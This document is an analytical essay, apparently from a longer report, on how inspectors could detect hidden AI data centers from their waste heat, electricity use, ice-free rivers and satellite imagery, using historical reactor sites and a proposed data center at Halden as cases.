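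On the large river, the warming is almost undetectable after full mixing, so an observer has to look near the outlet. If heat spreads as dissolved radioactivity from Zheleznogorsk did in 1994, the water 250 m downstream of the outlet would be 1 to 3 °C warmer than its surroundings for a 1,000 MW site, 0.3 to 0.9 °C for 300 MW and less than 0.1 °C for 30 MW. A sensor like ASTER, which can distinguish differences of about 0.2 °C, should detect the warming from the 1,000 MW site if the warm strip fills a few pixels. It might detect the 300 MW site and would almost certainly miss the 30 MW site. These estimates rest on a few samples from a single river, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two elsewhere.

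The small river warms much more, but it is narrower than a thermal pixel. If the pixel is 100 m wide, only a fifth of it is water, so a 3.6 °C rise in the river appears as a rise of about 0.7 °C in the pixel. The temperature of the banks can vary by more than that between sun and shade.

Ordinary photographs may do better in a cold winter. At 30 MW, the heat would keep about 50,000 square metres of either river free of ice. That area would cover 200,000 pixels in a satellite image with pixels half a metre wide, so the gap in the ice would be obvious. Its cause would be harder to identify, because rapids and springs also keep water from freezing, and a dam can keep a river open for a great distance.

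### Where a data center differs from a reactor

Water probably left AD at up to about 95 °C, but the water that cools a data center's chips is usually no hotter than a warm bath, because the chips have to stay cool enough to work. Cooler water produces less steam and a less conspicuous thermal plume, but the plant has to move more of it. Removing 1,000 MW takes about 3 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 74 °C, as it probably did at A-1, and about 24 if it warms by 10 °C. The intake, pipes and outlet therefore have to be several times larger, and an observer is more likely to see them being built. The total heat is the same in both cases, so it can keep roughly the same area free of ice.

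Cooler water also has fewer uses. The paper mill at Halden needed steam at around 200 °C, which a data center cannot supply directly. Homes can use lukewarm water if heat pumps raise its temperature, but they need little heat in summer. This helps an inspector somewhat, because fewer customers could absorb a large load all year.

For an inspector, the most useful difference between a buried reactor and a buried data center is how much electricity each has to bring in. A reactor makes its heat from uranium that a few trucks can deliver, so the power lines to the underground area at Dodonovo probably carried less than 1% as much power as the reactors made in heat. A data center that gives off 1,000 MW of heat has to bring in 1,000 MW of electricity, which requires high-voltage lines, large transformers and a grid that can spare the power.

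Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring this supply through grid data or with instruments, then converting the energy into an estimate of computation. They compare this to economists checking China's reported growth against its electricity use. They warn that the conversion is coarse and may reveal only large violations. The same 100 MW can do very different amounts of computing depending on the chips, and an outsider does not know whether the chips are training a model or doing something else. Still, the measurement gives an upper limit on computation, and American analysts made similar estimates for Soviet uranium enrichment plants.

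A site could generate its own electricity, but it would also have to remove the power station's waste heat. At an efficiency of 33%, a 300 MW data center and its generators would together release 900 MW of heat. The site would also need a supply of fuel, and burning gas or coal produces exhaust. An inspector who finds no power lines should therefore look for more heat than the computers alone would produce.

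Buried computers are harder to inspect because their cooling water carries no radioactive tracer. Radioactivity from Zheleznogorsk and Lucens stayed measurable for years, but warm water leaves no comparable trace. At Rennesøy, Statsforvalteren also forbids using chemicals to control marine growth in the cooling water, so the discharge should not contain those either. Sampling the mud ten years later would not show whether the computers had been running, so an inspector has to measure while the site operates or find archived images from that time.

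Computing is also easier to divide among sites. A production reactor needs its fuel and graphite together in one core, while computers in different places can work on parts of the same job if the links between them are fast enough. How much this slows the training of a large model depends on the training method and the links. Ten 30 MW sites release as much heat as one 300 MW site, but each warms its own river only a tenth as much as the single site would. Wasil and colleagues list computing spread over several smaller sites as a limit of detection without access.

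Dividing the load does little to hide the chip purchases, because the total number stays about the same. Ten sites also need ten power connections, ten sets of builders and technicians, and data links between them. Thermal images become less useful, while customs records and informants keep most of their value or gain some. A limit on the size of each site would miss this arrangement, but governments could cover it by limiting a country's total computing.

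Observation from space has improved greatly since the 1960s, when an analyst had to wait for a spy plane or a capsule of film, and neither could measure the temperature of water. Commercial satellites now take pictures with pixels well under a metre wide. The Federation of American Scientists puts their price at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what countries tell it and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used commercial images to show new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Such images could also reveal excavation for a large data center.

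Thermal sensors on satellites have improved less than cameras. The American satellites Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 record thermal radiation in pixels about 100 m wide, not much smaller than Landsat-5's 120 m, though they can distinguish smaller temperature differences. Together they pass over a given place every eight days, but cloud blocks the view on many passes. Ordinary optical satellites take sharper pictures, but they record reflected sunlight, not heat. Improvements since the 1960s therefore help an inspector detect construction and equipment more than warm water.

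### The data center proposed at Halden

The Saugbrugs mill, near the Halden reactor, may become a data center. Norske Skog (2026) announced on 27 February that the mill had signed a letter of intent with Green Mountain to study the idea. Swinhoe (2026) reported in a trade publication in March that the letter was non-binding and that the companies had not said how large the project would be.

This project would be above ground, preferably in the hall of paper machine 6, which a rockslide damaged in 2023. The owner has repaired the building but not the machine. The main plans are published in *Planprogram til detaljregulering for Saugbrugs næringsområde*, which the consultancy Asplan Viak prepared for the mill. The document provides for two public consultations of six weeks each, open meetings and a political decision in March 2027.

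According to Asplan Viak, the mill has the right to draw up to 200 MW from the grid. The hall could hold a data center of 120 to 200 MW, which is 6 to 10 times the reactor's thermal power in 2007. The capacity depends mainly on whether the builders can fit in an extra floor. An alternative site, a former helipad, could take 80 to 120 MW.

The early design would release its heat to the air instead of the river. Asplan Viak expects a yard of chillers running day and night, and a noise limit of 40 decibels would apply. River cooling remains possible but would need its own discharge permit and an assessment of the effect on the water, which is already in poor ecological condition below the mill. If the full 200 MW went into the Tista at the 20 cubic metres a second assumed earlier, the river would warm by 2.4 °C. In the minutes of a planning meeting, Halden kommune's *Referat oppstartsmøte* (2025),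 municipal officials ask the planners to study whether a district heating network could use the heat.

The mill might not be there to take any of the heat. On the day of the Green Mountain announcement, Norske Skog's *NND to acquire properties at Saugbrugs* (2026) reported the property sale to the decommissioning agency. The sale includes the hall of paper machines 4 and 5. The agency expects to take over the hall in the second half of 2028, for work that will last 25 to 30 years. Asplan Viak writes that this area had looked attractive for the data center until the agency said it needed the space. Norske Skog is also considering whether to rebuild machine 6 for magazine paper and packaging. In July, its *Record deliveries for packaging paper* (2026) said the company expected to finish both studies in the second half of 2026. If the data center takes the hall of machine 6 and Norske Skog does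 not move its papermaking elsewhere on the site, the mill, which once used the reactor's steam, could close.

The proposal shows an inspector how measuring the wrong thing can mislead. With air cooling, a thermal survey of the Tista would not detect a data center up to ten times as powerful as the reactor, because the heat would rise from the chiller yard a short distance away. Coarser satellite images might miss the chillers too, since the Federation of American Scientists advises that their small fans are generally distinct only in images with pixels smaller than 30 cm.

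Air cooling would also be hard to hide at a large buried site. Removing 30 MW with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 9 million cubic metres an hour, more than the highest figure reported for the entire ventilation system at Zheleznogorsk. The air has to enter and leave the rock through openings, and the fans make noise. Piping the heat to coolers outside allows smaller openings but leaves the coolers in the open.

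### What to measure

Thermometers in the river can work much better than a satellite if the inspector can get near the water. With one upstream of the suspected outlet and another downstream, where the water has mixed, the inspector can rearrange the first heat formula to calculate the heat load.

If the two readings together are reliable to 0.05 °C, the uncertainty on the small river is about 4 MW, which is small enough to detect a site the size of Halden or Lucens. On the large river, it is about 420 MW. Sunlight, tributaries and natural cooling between the instruments add to the error on both rivers, so the inspector would need to measure over several weeks, at different times of day.

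The different measurements can fail for different reasons, which is the main argument for combining them:

| Measurement | What a positive result can establish | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal images of water | Heat is entering at a certain place | Small loads, big rivers, heat that goes into the air |
| Thermometers in the water | The size of the heat load, if the flow is known | A discharge outside the measured stretch |
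| Winter images of ice | Water there is warmer than expected | Mild weather, drifting ice, water that is open anyway |
| Electricity supply | An upper limit on the computing load | Generation on site, power recorded under another use |
| Optical images over several years | Tunnelling, substations, intakes, cooling equipment | Work completed before the images began; the purpose of the work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the site is for | Nobody with knowledge has come forward |

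The heat a site gives off should match the electricity it draws. If a supposed mine draws 300 MW and its known machinery can account for only 50 MW, nearly all of the other 250 MW will end up as heat. If the inspector finds that heat, an innocent error in the grid records becomes a much less likely explanation for the gap. The two figures together still do not prove that computers are using the power.

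Heat is also a late sign because it appears only once the computers are running, whereas Wasil and colleagues want a warning before a country gains any meaningful advantage. At Zheleznogorsk, an observer could have found signs of construction for up to eight years before any reactor produced heat. Builders could probably prepare a data center much faster, especially a small one. Regular optical images are therefore better for early warning, and thermal measurements are better for checking whether a suspicious site has begun to operate.

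### How to read a null result

A null result is a search that finds nothing. How much it should reassure an inspector depends on how likely the search was to find a site if one existed. Suppose that other evidence gives a 10% chance of a hidden data center in a certain valley. If a survey would detect such a site 80% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

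If the survey would detect a site only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 10% to about 9%. By the estimates above, a thermal image of a large river would detect a 1,000 MW site close to 80% of the time in good conditions, and a 30 MW site well under 10% of the time. The same image can therefore be good evidence against a very large site but almost no evidence against a small one, and a report that only lists the river as clear would hide this difference.

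Repeating the survey helps only if the reasons for failure change between attempts. Clouds can clear, although ten cloudy passes and one clear one still provide only one observation. If the site releases its heat to the air, more images of the river won't detect it, even if they are all clear. It would then be better to spend the money on measuring something else, such as the electricity supply.

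An agreement could make null results more convincing. Wasil and colleagues point to START, the American and Soviet (later Russian) treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, as a model for commitments to exchange data and not to interfere with each other's satellites. For a search based on heat, the most useful data would be hourly river flows and temperatures, the grid connections of large users and the permits for cooling water. The Halden planning documents already give the grid limit and the intended form of cooling for a data center that does not exist yet, and a satellite could not have established either. A government could falsify such records, but it would have to keep them consistent with one another and with satellite observations.

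Inspectors could also test their methods in advance. Rennesøy is a declared data center in a mountain, with an outlet into a fjord. A team that knew only the region could try to find it and estimate its load from outside, then check the estimate against the operator's electricity meter. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises of this kind, in which one group tries to defeat another's methods. Trials at declared sites of different sizes would replace the assumed 80% and 10% with measured detection rates.
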